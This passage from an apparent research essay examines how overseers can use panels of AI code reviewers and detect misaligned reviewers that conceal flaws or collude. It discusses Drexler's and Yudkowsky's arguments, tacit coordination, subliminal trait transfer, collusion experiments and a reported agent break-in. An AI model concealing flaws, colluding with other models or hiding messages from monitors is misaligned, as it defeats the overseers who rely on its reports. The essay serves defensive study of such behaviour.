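The alarm doesn't show which grader failed, because different answer keys would make different graders wrong. There are no false alarms as long as every question has a right answer. If the overseer has a proposed answer key, the method can treat it as one more grader, and an alarm may then mean that the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) took a similar approach, using three models to look for faulty keys. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images, all the usable answers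 agreed with each other and contradicted the official key. Some of those keys may be wrong, but when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, so a shared mistake is also plausible.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose four of the five reviewers call a change "clean" and the fifth calls it "flawed". The fifth may have raised the alarm by chance, which the overseer can test by running every model several more times. If false alarms had a 5% probability and were independent between runs, three more in a row would happen only once in 8,000 times. But repetition can't rule out a mistake that a model makes consistently. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented multiple-choice questions to twelve models with the options in different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer every time to between 12% and 27% of the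 questions.

The models may also have understood the question differently. One may read "Is this change safe?" as "Is the change free of flaws?" and another as "Does the change add flaws to those already in the program?" The overseer can reword the question, keeping its meaning the same, to see which verdicts depend on the phrasing, and then state it more precisely to see whether the models converge. Ambiguity seems to be a common cause of disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more about texts that human readers also disagreed about. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), when two AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. However, the people agreed on the other 73%, so most of the judges' disagreements probably had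 another cause.

The fifth model may have information that the others lack, such as a weakness in a software library. The overseer should ask it for evidence that anyone can check, such as an input that gives an unauthorized user access. If the input works, the flaw is real, even if the overseer distrusts the model. The overseer can also show the evidence to the other four models and see whether their reports change.

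*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested how models respond to contrary evidence, using medical questions on which eight candidate answers had all agreed. When the models saw retrieved documents that contradicted the shared answer, the majority answer changed on 14.0–26.5% of the questions where it had been wrong and on 3.3–5.5% of those where it had been right. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without showing them any documents, changed none of 746 answers. So asking models to doubt themselves is a poor substitute for giving them evidence. Even with the evidence, most of the wrong answers did not change. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers much more readily, but that included up to 28.3% of its correct answers.

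If the models agree about the facts but give different verdicts, they probably differ in values. All five might report that the change lets administrators log in without leaving a record, while only one considers that unacceptable. More evidence will not resolve the disagreement, so a person has to decide what the organisation will accept.

Deception is the hardest cause to establish. The four models may be hiding a flaw, or the fifth may have invented one to block the change or waste the overseer's time. Repeating or rewording the question doesn't help much, because a capable deceiver can keep its story consistent. Checkable evidence helps settle whether the flaw exists, since an invented flaw won't survive a test. It reveals less about motive, because once the fifth model has demonstrated a real flaw, models that concealed it can say they missed it, just as honest models would. A human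 reviewer can also ask the four models to review unrelated code with the same kind of flaw. If they reliably find it there, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation for their original reports.

### One alarm among five

These follow-ups cost time, so the overseer has to decide whether a single alarm justifies them. As before, 10% of changes have a flaw, a sound model catches 80% of flaws, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean changes. If all five models are sound and independent, the probability that one particular model raises the only alarm is 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00128 on a flawed change and 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.0407 on a clean one. The probability of a flaw is then

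(0.1 × 0.00128) / (0.1 × 0.00128 + 0.9 × 0.0407) = 0.0035

or 0.35%. Sound models so rarely miss a flaw four times over that the alarm is almost certainly false.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that four of the five models are concealing flaws, with each of the five equally likely to be the honest one. The four report "clean" on every flawed change and behave like sound models on clean changes. A flawed change then produces exactly one alarm with probability 0.95 × 0.0064 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0461, where 0.0064 is five times 0.00128. For a clean change, the probability is still five times 0.0407, or 0.204. The chance of a flaw after a lone alarm rises to 2.5%, compared with 0.15% after a unanimous "clean".

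| Models reporting "flawed" | Share of all changes, with possible concealment | Probability of a flaw, all sound and independent | Probability of a flaw, 5% chance that four conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7% | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 or 5 | 7.0% | over 99% | over 99% |

If some models may be concealing flaws, about one in 41 alarms raised by only one model is right, compared with one in 287 if all the models are sound. If an investigation would reliably find the flaw, it is worth doing when a missed flaw costs more than about 41 times as much as the investigation. A change to a login system easily meets that condition, but a change to the colour of a button may not. When two models raise an alarm, the change is nearly always worth investigating, although a majority vote would still pass it.

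The chance of a flaw also depends heavily on which model dissents. Suppose four of the models come from one developer, and the overseer sees a 5% chance that those four are concealing flaws together. If the fifth model raises the only alarm, the chance of a flaw is 10%, about what it was before anyone reported. If one of the four raises it, they cannot all be concealing a flaw, and the chance is only 0.33%. An overseer who only counts alarms would treat the two cases alike, although the first is thirty times as likely to involve a flaw. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary mistakes, that errors shared by most judges affect a consensus differently from errors confined to a smaller group.

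In the version where any four models might be concealing, if an investigation confirms a flaw that only one model reported, the probability that the other four were concealing it rises from 5% to 87%. This assumes that the only alternative is that all four missed the flaw independently. A shared blind spot would produce the same reports, and because models often make the same mistakes, it may account for much of that 87%. Either way, the overseer has good reason to recheck other changes that those four models passed.

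The value of a lone alarm depends heavily on how often sound models raise false alarms. If they did so on 0.5% of clean changes instead of 5%, 17% of changes with a lone alarm would be flawed, and only 2.7% of all changes would have one. Requiring a demonstration that the overseer can run with every alarm would have a similar effect if it filtered out most false alarms.

AI judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels for violations of human rights principles. Three of them missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, in one case by about twenty to one, while the fourth did the reverse. An alarm from a judge that seldom raises false ones deserves more weight, but the overseer needs to measure each judge's error rates to know which judges those are.

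*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three AI judges on factual claims for which the evidence conflicted. In 27 cases, the panel wrongly settled on one side. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these, but in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had reported the conflict. Reading the minority reports could therefore have exposed about half of the errors. These figures cover only cases where the panel was wrong, so they don't show how often a lone dissenter is right.

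### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Several recent experiments measured how well disagreement predicts errors in general. Many report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and used a second model to look for errors. In one version, the second model also answered the question, and a different answer counted as a warning. In another, the second model only read the first model's answer, and they measured how improbable the words were according to the second model. They compared both methods with asking the second model directly whether the answer was right, and with having the first model answer ten times to see how much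 the meaning varied.

| Warning signal (average AUROC) | General knowledge | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model finds the answer improbable | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| First model varies over ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model judges the answer wrong when asked | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

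Asking the second model for a verdict was barely better than guessing, except in mathematics, where it was still the weakest method. Having it do the task itself worked much better. This suggests that reviewers should work out what the code does before they see anyone else's conclusion. But all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and in these comparisons the second model was more accurate than the first. Current models may well be better at judging answers.

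Disagreement probably worked best in mathematics because there are many possible wrong numbers, and two models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same number. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the wrong answers to a question, any answer that appears more than half the time must be right. In its experiments, wrong answers were more concentrated than that, so the required level of agreement was typically between 67% and 75%. When there is only one possible wrong answer, as when the choice is between "flawed" and "clean", no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

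Comparing models can also reveal errors that asking one model repeatedly would miss. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two from each. Combining the variation within a model with the differences between models raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. Even among the 5% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. The method was weaker on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing summaries. It also improved results for larger models on a test of factual questions, but only from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

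An overseer also needs to know how many errors a person would catch by checking every answer on which the models disagree, and how many correct decisions that person would check unnecessarily. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) gives figures that we can use to estimate both rates. Three models marked about 1,000 short answers, and their average mark led to the wrong decision on 156. All three models were wrong on 89 of these, which leaves 67 errors among the 155 answers on which they disagreed. Sending every disagreement to a person would therefore have been useful, but it would have caught only 43% of the panel's errors, and the person would also have had to check about 10% of its correct decisions.

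The results for code are less encouraging. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of AI judges that voted on whether programs were correct. When a single vote could have changed the result, the panels passed 53.6% of the incorrect programs and rejected 33.7% of the correct ones, so a close vote is a good reason to call in a human reviewer. But when the vote was not close, the panels still passed 39.1% of the incorrect programs. An overseer who checked only close votes would therefore miss many incorrect programs.

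*Wrong Together* (2026) found the same limitation in an unrelated task, where models simulated people's survey responses. Disagreement between models predicted which estimated differences between groups were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.87. But referring the most disputed 20% to humans lowered the error rate among the remaining estimates only from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only estimates that the researchers could clearly classify as right or wrong. Disagreement ranked the estimates well by risk, but so many were wrong that removing the riskiest fifth was not enough.

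### When disagreement fails to expose misalignment

These experiments measured mistakes by models that were presumably trying to answer correctly. A deceptive model can choose when to give a false report, so the detection rates may not apply to misaligned models.

Disagreement cannot expose a flaw that all the models share. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), which presents an earlier version of Corrada-Emmanuel's method, compares the alarm to a smoke detector, a simple device within a larger safety system. Models that behave alike never set it off, whether they are right or wrong. Gorbett and Jana found a similar failure in one pair of equally accurate models on trivia questions. The second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

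How much this matters for ordinary mistakes depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems. Such agreement is rarer than the joint failures Chen measured, because models can all be wrong and still give different answers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the four models agreed six times on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four came from shared habits, such as giving the energy of a reaction per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Shared misalignment could likewise leave a panel with no dissent.

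A misaligned model that lies only when the stakes are high is also hard to detect from its record of disagreements. Two sound reviewers with the error rates above disagree on about 12% of changes. If one of them instead lies about one change in 1,000, this rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the overseer would need hundreds of thousands of changes to distinguish that from chance. Disagreement can still expose the lie when it happens, if another model finds the flaw and reports it. So the overseer shouldn't dismiss an alarm on an important change just because the models that contradict it have been reliable on routine ones.

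On questions of value, two models can disagree without either being wrong. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user wants a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50% cost saving without caveats. They scored how strongly the responses of twelve models favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

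Much of this disagreement seems to come from the instructions that developers give their models. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. All five failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Many failures involved rules that conflicted or could be read in several ways. The rates are rough because the three AI judges that did the checking agreed with each other only 68–77% of the time.

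Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where one model differed sharply from at least nine of the other eleven. Some of these outliers were clearly misbehaving. For example, when an undecided voter asked which candidate to choose, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, which Zhang and colleagues count as misalignment because it breaks political neutrality. Others were too cautious and refused requests that most models treated as harmless. An unusual answer is therefore worth reading, but it does not by itself show that the model is misaligned. If the reviewers disagree about whether administrators may log in without leaving a record, the overseer should first check whether the organisation has given the reviewers a rule about it.

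## What counts as collusion, and the argument over whether it can be prevented

A misaligned reviewer gains little by hiding a flaw in the program if another reviewer reports it. It needs the other four to miss the flaw or keep quiet too. If several models keep quiet because each expects the others to, they are colluding, and the overseer can no longer count on one of them to expose the rest.

### Defining collusion

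*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion broadly as undesired cooperation, and also gives a narrower definition from economics, in which several actors jointly break a rule to gain an advantage at others' expense. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate, for instance at secret meetings, and tacit if they only watch and match each other's moves.

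The definition used here also requires that each model act against the overseer because it expects the others to do the same. Two questions help distinguish collusion from other behaviour that produces similar reports.

| Case | Is a model trying to mislead the overseer? | Does its behaviour depend on what it expects of the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error: five models miss the same flaw | No | No |
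| Legitimate cooperation: two models divide the files between them | No | Yes |
| One model fools four honest reviewers | Only the deceiver | It expects to fool them, not to get their help |
| Separate deception: each model would hide the flaw whatever the others did | Yes | No |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes |

These cases call for different remedies. If one model is fooling the others, the overseer can keep the reviewers apart. If several models are colluding, it may help to make each of them doubt that the others will stay silent, but that would not work on models that would each hide the flaw whatever the others did.

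The expectation need not be a conscious plan. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. Such a program may have no representation of collusion, even though its prices depend on how its rivals behave. Idowu and colleagues point out that a system without such a representation may be unable to report its own collusion.

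In practice, the second question in the table is hard to answer. The overseer could tell one reviewer that the others have already flagged the change, and see whether it changes its verdict from "clean" to "flawed". But an honest reviewer might also look again and find the flaw. Models often make the same mistakes, so a unanimous but false "clean" does not by itself show that they colluded.

### Copies, focal points and inherited traits

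If all five reviewers are copies of one model, and each would report "clean" whatever the others did, their agreement has a common cause and is not collusion. But a copy may take into account that the others are likely to decide as it does.

Suppose two copies of a model have seen a flaw they would like to keep. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If both report the flaw, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. But a copy that expects the other to reach the same decision compares only 3 with 1 and stays silent, so the two can collude without exchanging a message, which is called tacit coordination. The overseer should count the copies as one source of information however they reason, because they may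 give false answers that support each other even when they receive different questions.

Models that are not copies can coordinate through a focal point, an option that stands out enough that each expects the others to choose it. For misaligned code reviewers, the verdict "clean" is an easy focal point because sound reviewers give it to most changes anyway. Each reviewer only has to guess that the others also want the flaw to get through, and they don't need to agree on a story. Asking reviewers to describe what the code does, instead of giving a verdict, removes this easy option. Idowu and colleagues warn that models built on the same underlying model are more likely to find the same focal point. But if each model prefers that option and would choose it whatever the others did, their choices are correlated but not collusive.

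Models can also acquire the same trait through training data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, trained a student on 10,000 of them and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. When they trained and tested the student with its default standing instructions, numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to as much as 50%. With instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 98%.

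The effect was fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with the default instructions but tested it without any, the share was at most 13%. They trained the student with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trait transferred best with an intermediate number of new weights, and did not transfer when they retrained the whole model. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

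Nief and colleagues may overgeneralize when they conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even an effect confined to LoRA could matter, because developers often use LoRA and may well deploy a model with the same standing instructions it had in training.

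Subliminal learning is not collusion, because the student isn't acting on any expectation about the teacher. But it could give several models the same hidden goal even if their developers had checked the training data for suspicious content. If each model could guess that the others shared the goal, they would have a reason to keep quiet about the same flaw. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results provide little evidence either way about whether a tendency to deceive an overseer spreads in this way.

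### Drexler's argument that overseers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler proposes getting trustworthy answers from several untrusted AI systems. He has in mind systems that answer questions far better than people can, which an overseer might want to use on problems of AI safety. The usual objection is that the systems would collude.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replies that whether collusion succeeds depends on conditions the overseer can largely choose. He lists five conditions that help collusion, each paired with an opposite that disrupts it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth pair, on communication.

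| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | In the panel of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Few | Many | Five is a small number |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Three colluders can win a majority vote, but all five must collude if the overseer investigates every alarm |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Models from different developers, some with the task of finding others' mistakes |
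| Communication | Any model can reach any other | Few and limited channels | Reviewers cannot see each other's reports |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Each review starts with no memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge | All the models know these conditions, and know that the others do | Models lack knowledge of their strategic situation | Reviewers don't know who else is on the panel |

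Economists have reached similar conclusions about companies. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly and its members can see each other's actions. To remain stable, a cartel has to detect and punish members who cheat, which is hard if decisions are secret and members don't expect to meet again.

Drexler also argues that engineers have practical reasons to choose the conditions that disrupt collusion. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and critics with different backgrounds catch more bad answers. Using a fixed model on each new problem gives stable results and leaves the model with no memory of earlier problems. Engineers would also naturally give each system only the information its task requires.

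Practical considerations can also make collusion harder to prevent. In a 2022 discussion of Drexler's argument, one participant noted that developers would connect many models to the internet because that is where they earn money, which makes communication hard to restrict. The participant added that language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Drexler answered that these examples show that some conditions fail for some sets of models, but not that every possible arrangement fails.

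He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, even if almost isolated, infer that others like them exist and decide to collude. He argues that such systems would also infer that very different systems exist, including critics and competitors, and would recognise collusion as risky or infeasible. But this seems to weaken another part of his argument. If the systems can work out their situation from so little information, an overseer can't rely on keeping them ignorant of it, and preventing collusion depends more on the other conditions.

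Drexler concludes that adding untrusted systems can make an arrangement safer. He rejects the view that highly capable systems would collude in every arrangement, but claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. He cites AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion relied on many implicit assumptions. Christiano wanted someone to state the argument explicitly so he could assess those assumptions. Seven years later, Drexler said he had still not seen anyone do so.

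### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, replied to Drexler in the 2022 discussion. He imagined twenty systems, all much more intelligent than their overseer. He thought it was hubris for people to expect that they could get these systems to betray each other if the systems would all do better by cooperating.

In his view, the systems could collude even if their goals differed, as long as they could all gain from it. Each could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it predicted enough cooperation in return. People could not join this bargain because they cannot model the systems well enough. The systems might also find a strategy that nobody had foreseen, so blocking every known method of collusion would give little assurance.

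Drexler did not think this addressed his proposal, and said that dismissing promising approaches would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the others, but doubted that developers could find such a set with current training methods, which leave a model's inner workings obscure.

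He was more willing to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger systems built six months later. Drexler thought that systems with limited tasks could still design strong defences and search them for weaknesses, if people deployed them early enough.

Drexler also objected to treating every intelligent system as a mind with goals. A language model can know a great deal, and even simulate an agent, without being one. If this is right, many panels contain no model with goals that would lead it to collude. But this argument does not help an overseer who suspects that some models on the panel have goals of their own.

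Yudkowsky also worried that models watching each other for deception must think about other minds, adversaries and lies, as they would need to do to deceive people. He would prefer a single system that works on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. A code reviewer that has to consider whether another model planted a flaw would set off that alarm.

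The demand for a theorem settles little for the overseer. Drexler can refute the claim that collusion is inevitable with a single arrangement that would resist it, but the overseer needs to know how likely it is that the panel in use would resist collusion, and neither side offers a way to estimate that.

### Whether the models' interests are opposed

Another participant in the discussion argued that AI systems with unrelated long-term goals would be enemies, because they would compete for the same resources and any alliance would last only until one could overpower the other. A third participant, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that two such systems would still have good reason to cooperate against people first.

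Two AI systems can benefit from cooperating against their overseers even if their goals differ. Suppose each system values controlling all resources at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they overthrow their overseers and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. If the overseers shut both systems down, each gets 0, so both prefer the coin toss. They would be indifferent only if each considered the other's victory as bad as its own victory is good, because the other's victory would then be worth −1 and the coin toss would also average 0.

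Yudkowsky thought that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but that creating them would take far more control over goals than developers have. The opponent replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy, since one can replace "maximise" with "minimise". That is true of a written goal, but developers who reward one model for planting flaws and another for finding them cannot be sure that either will come to want what they rewarded.

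The opponent's better point was that people are also possible allies. With two AI systems and one group of people, any two of the three might combine against the third. A system whose goals were at least partly compatible with human interests might do better by siding with people. The coin-toss example shows why two AI systems could benefit from an alliance against people, but not that they would form this alliance instead of another.

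How much the models have in common also depends on what is at stake. They might all want to avoid being shut down, whatever their other goals, but a flaw in a login system may be useful to only one of them. The others would then gain nothing from hiding it unless they expected a favour in return, and reviewers that have no memory and can't identify each other would struggle to trade favours.

### How much depends on separate decisions

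If each of ten models would independently expose a plot with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten always make the same decision, the chance is only 10%. Doubling the panel to twenty raises the chance to 88% if the models decide independently, but leaves it at 10% if they all decide alike.

Whether joining the plot is worthwhile also depends on how the models' decisions are connected. Suppose a model gains G if the plot succeeds, loses L if another model exposes the plot, and gets 0 if it exposes the plot itself. If each of the other nine independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Silence is then worthwhile only if 0.39G is greater than 0.61L, so G has to be more than about 1.6 times L. But if the model expects all the others to decide as it does, it can take its own silence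 as a sign that they will stay silent too, and any positive G is enough.

Most of Drexler's argument therefore rests on the premise that models decide separately whether to expose a plot. If they don't, a large panel adds little protection. Giving the models different training, goals and information is a way to make them decide separately. Yudkowsky in effect denies the premise for systems that can predict each other well. Nobody has shown that superintelligent systems could coordinate this way without communicating, although experiments can measure how often current models collude. One reader who found Drexler convincing still thought that preventing collusion would require careful design and a large panel, and that two unconstrained systems would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable.

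The overseer also has to act when only one model reports a plot. With the error rates used earlier, a lone alarm among five reviewers is nearly always false, so an overseer who only counts votes would dismiss the one model that exposed a real plot. If the overseer acts only when at least six of ten models expose the plot, ten independent models would reach that threshold about 0.015% of the time, compared with 10% for ten models that always decide alike. Independence therefore helps if the overseer investigates single reports, but it makes a plot less likely to be caught if the overseer waits for a majority.

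This may also explain a counterexample from the 2022 discussion. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large human conspiracies harder. Both can be right, since a coup may need only part of the circle's support, while a secret plot can fail if one member talks.

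### Borrowing remedies from human institutions

Governments and companies have long fought collusion among people. Idowu and colleagues group their methods into five kinds and propose a version of each for AI systems, but did not test the proposals. Some of the proposals work only if a model cares about the reward or penalty.

| Remedy | Human example | Version for AI models | Must the model care about a reward or penalty? |
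|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A €2.93 billion fine for truck makers that coordinated prices | Training penalties, loss of tools, exclusion | Yes, for a threat. No, for retraining or removal |
| Leniency | Immunity for the truck maker that revealed the cartel | Immunity for the first model to report | Yes |
| Monitoring | Searching bids for suspicious patterns | Logs of messages and actions, random audits | Only for deterrence |
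| Market design | Sealed bids | Separate reports, different information, varied models | Not for blocking coordination |
| Governance | Independent observers at procurement meetings | Outside audits, staged release, shutdown | No |

A fine deters a company because the company wants to keep its money. Similarly, the threat of exclusion deters a deployed model only if staying in use serves its goals. A penalty during training instead changes the model directly. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which programs that set prices for competing platforms reliably learned to collude. Penalising prices above the market average sharply reduced collusion, and large penalties brought it close to zero.

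These researchers knew what a suspicious price looked like, but an overseer who cannot recognise a false "clean" report cannot penalise it. A model may also learn to avoid the penalised patterns while continuing to collude. Removing a model stops it even if the threat of removal doesn't deter it, but a developer can bring back a slightly altered version under another name.

Leniency depends most on the model's goals. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. Such offers work by giving each member a reason to confess before the others do. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that applies this idea to pricing programs. A regulator promises to compensate the first program to cut its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. If the promise works, the cartel collapses and the regulator never has to pay.

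A model that wants only to keep a flaw in the program has no reason to enter such a race, and neither do copies that expect each other to stay silent. Even models that want the reward might make false accusations, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect it. The overseer of the code reviewers could reduce these problems by rewarding only evidence that anyone can check. Scoring rules that reward honesty are meant for cases where no such evidence is available.

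Monitoring can reveal collusion whether or not a model fears being caught. Idowu and colleagues recommend keeping records of messages, actions and memory, and replaying past episodes with communication altered or partly removed to see whether coordination persists. But tacit coordination leaves no messages, and models may hide messages in ordinary text. Investigators also need to work out what honest behaviour would have looked like, which is hard to know for new tasks.

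Market design largely overlaps with Drexler's conditions. Sealed bids stop companies from signalling to each other and let a cartel member secretly undercut the others to win the contract. An overseer who keeps the reviewers' reports separate gets the first benefit automatically, but the second requires models with goals they can advance by defecting. Mixing models may also help. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that using more language models and more varied algorithms reduced collusion on prices. Separation also stops honest reviewers from learning from each other's evidence, but an overseer can avoid much of this problem by collecting all the reports before sharing any evidence.

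Governance acts mainly on the people and companies that build and run the models, and they usually do care about penalties. Idowu and colleagues suggest, for example, that the team that trains a model for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest rotating models, as agencies rotate officials to keep them from getting too close to the companies they regulate. Rotation makes it harder for a reviewer to count on familiar partners, but it protects little if the replacements are close copies of the models they replace.

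## Experiments on whether AI models collude

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed about systems that nobody could yet test. Researchers can test current models, but the results depend a lot on what the models are told. Instructing models to collude tests whether they can, while giving them a goal that collusion would serve tests whether they collude without being told to. An overseer mainly wants to know whether models collude when they have the opportunity and nobody has encouraged them, which is harder to measure.

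### Agents with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in teams of agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. In one task, each agent claims a piece of software work. The team does best if its members choose important work that suits their skills and don't duplicate each other's choices. All the agents can write on a shared board, and the researchers also gave two of them a private channel.

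The researchers compared each team with the same team without the private channel. They measured the behaviour of the pair sharing the channel by its advantage, meaning how much closer the pair came to its best available outcomes than the other agents came to theirs. To measure what the agents planned, they had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. In one version of the experiment, they told the pair that it was a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. In the other, they added the channel without comment.

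| | Channel and instruction to collude | Channel only |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 15 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 15 of 19 | 2 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues call collusion in the last column "unprompted", but the evidence that the channel changed the agents' actions is weak. If the channel made no difference, chance would still favour the pair in 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time. Averaged over all the models, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 0.31 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no measurable effect on what the agents did. The channel clearly changed what they wrote, as the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

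GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 paired runs, the channel raised its pair's advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose the model for the large effect in its first ten runs, and the 50 seem to include those ten.

The messages are not very alarming. In the published example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Most overseers would call that legitimate cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

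Even agents instructed to collude often did it badly. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose actions that don't benefit them. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they could choose tasks before everyone else and better tasks were available. Detailed instructions to deceive and manipulate the other agents gave the pair a smaller advantage than a simple instruction to maximise its joint reward. An overseer who reads only messages may therefore flag plots that fail. Larger models showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

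The success of collusion depended heavily on the colluders' roles. In a simulated hospital, colluding agents reliably got what they wanted if one of them controlled the shared medical supplies, but colluding agents that ran individual departments often failed. Among five code reviewers with equal votes, none has that kind of control. A reviewer that summarised the other four's reports for the overseer would have it, and the overseer should check that reviewer more closely.

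Two simple countermeasures worked well against agents instructed to collude or mislead. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini, a second copy of the model read the private messages and posted any collusion on the shared board. This reduced the pair's advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4, although the interval for the reduction is wide (0.7 to 6.1). In another task, colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. Agents accepted it in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 once they could see a reliable record of the colleague's calendar.

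In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack and about 500 did not. But Drexler's argument depends on models exposing a plot, so it is not enough that some stayed out.

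### Reviewers with secret instructions

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) created a task that closely resembles the example of the five reviewers, in that the agents have to reach a verdict rather than share out work. A board of agents discusses a proposed code change and then votes on whether to merge it. Each of the 36 changes contains a flaw, such as a missing access check, so the right decision is to ask for corrections. Some agents receive secret instructions to get the change approved without anyone noticing, along with a motive, a cover story and, if there are at least two such agents, a private channel.

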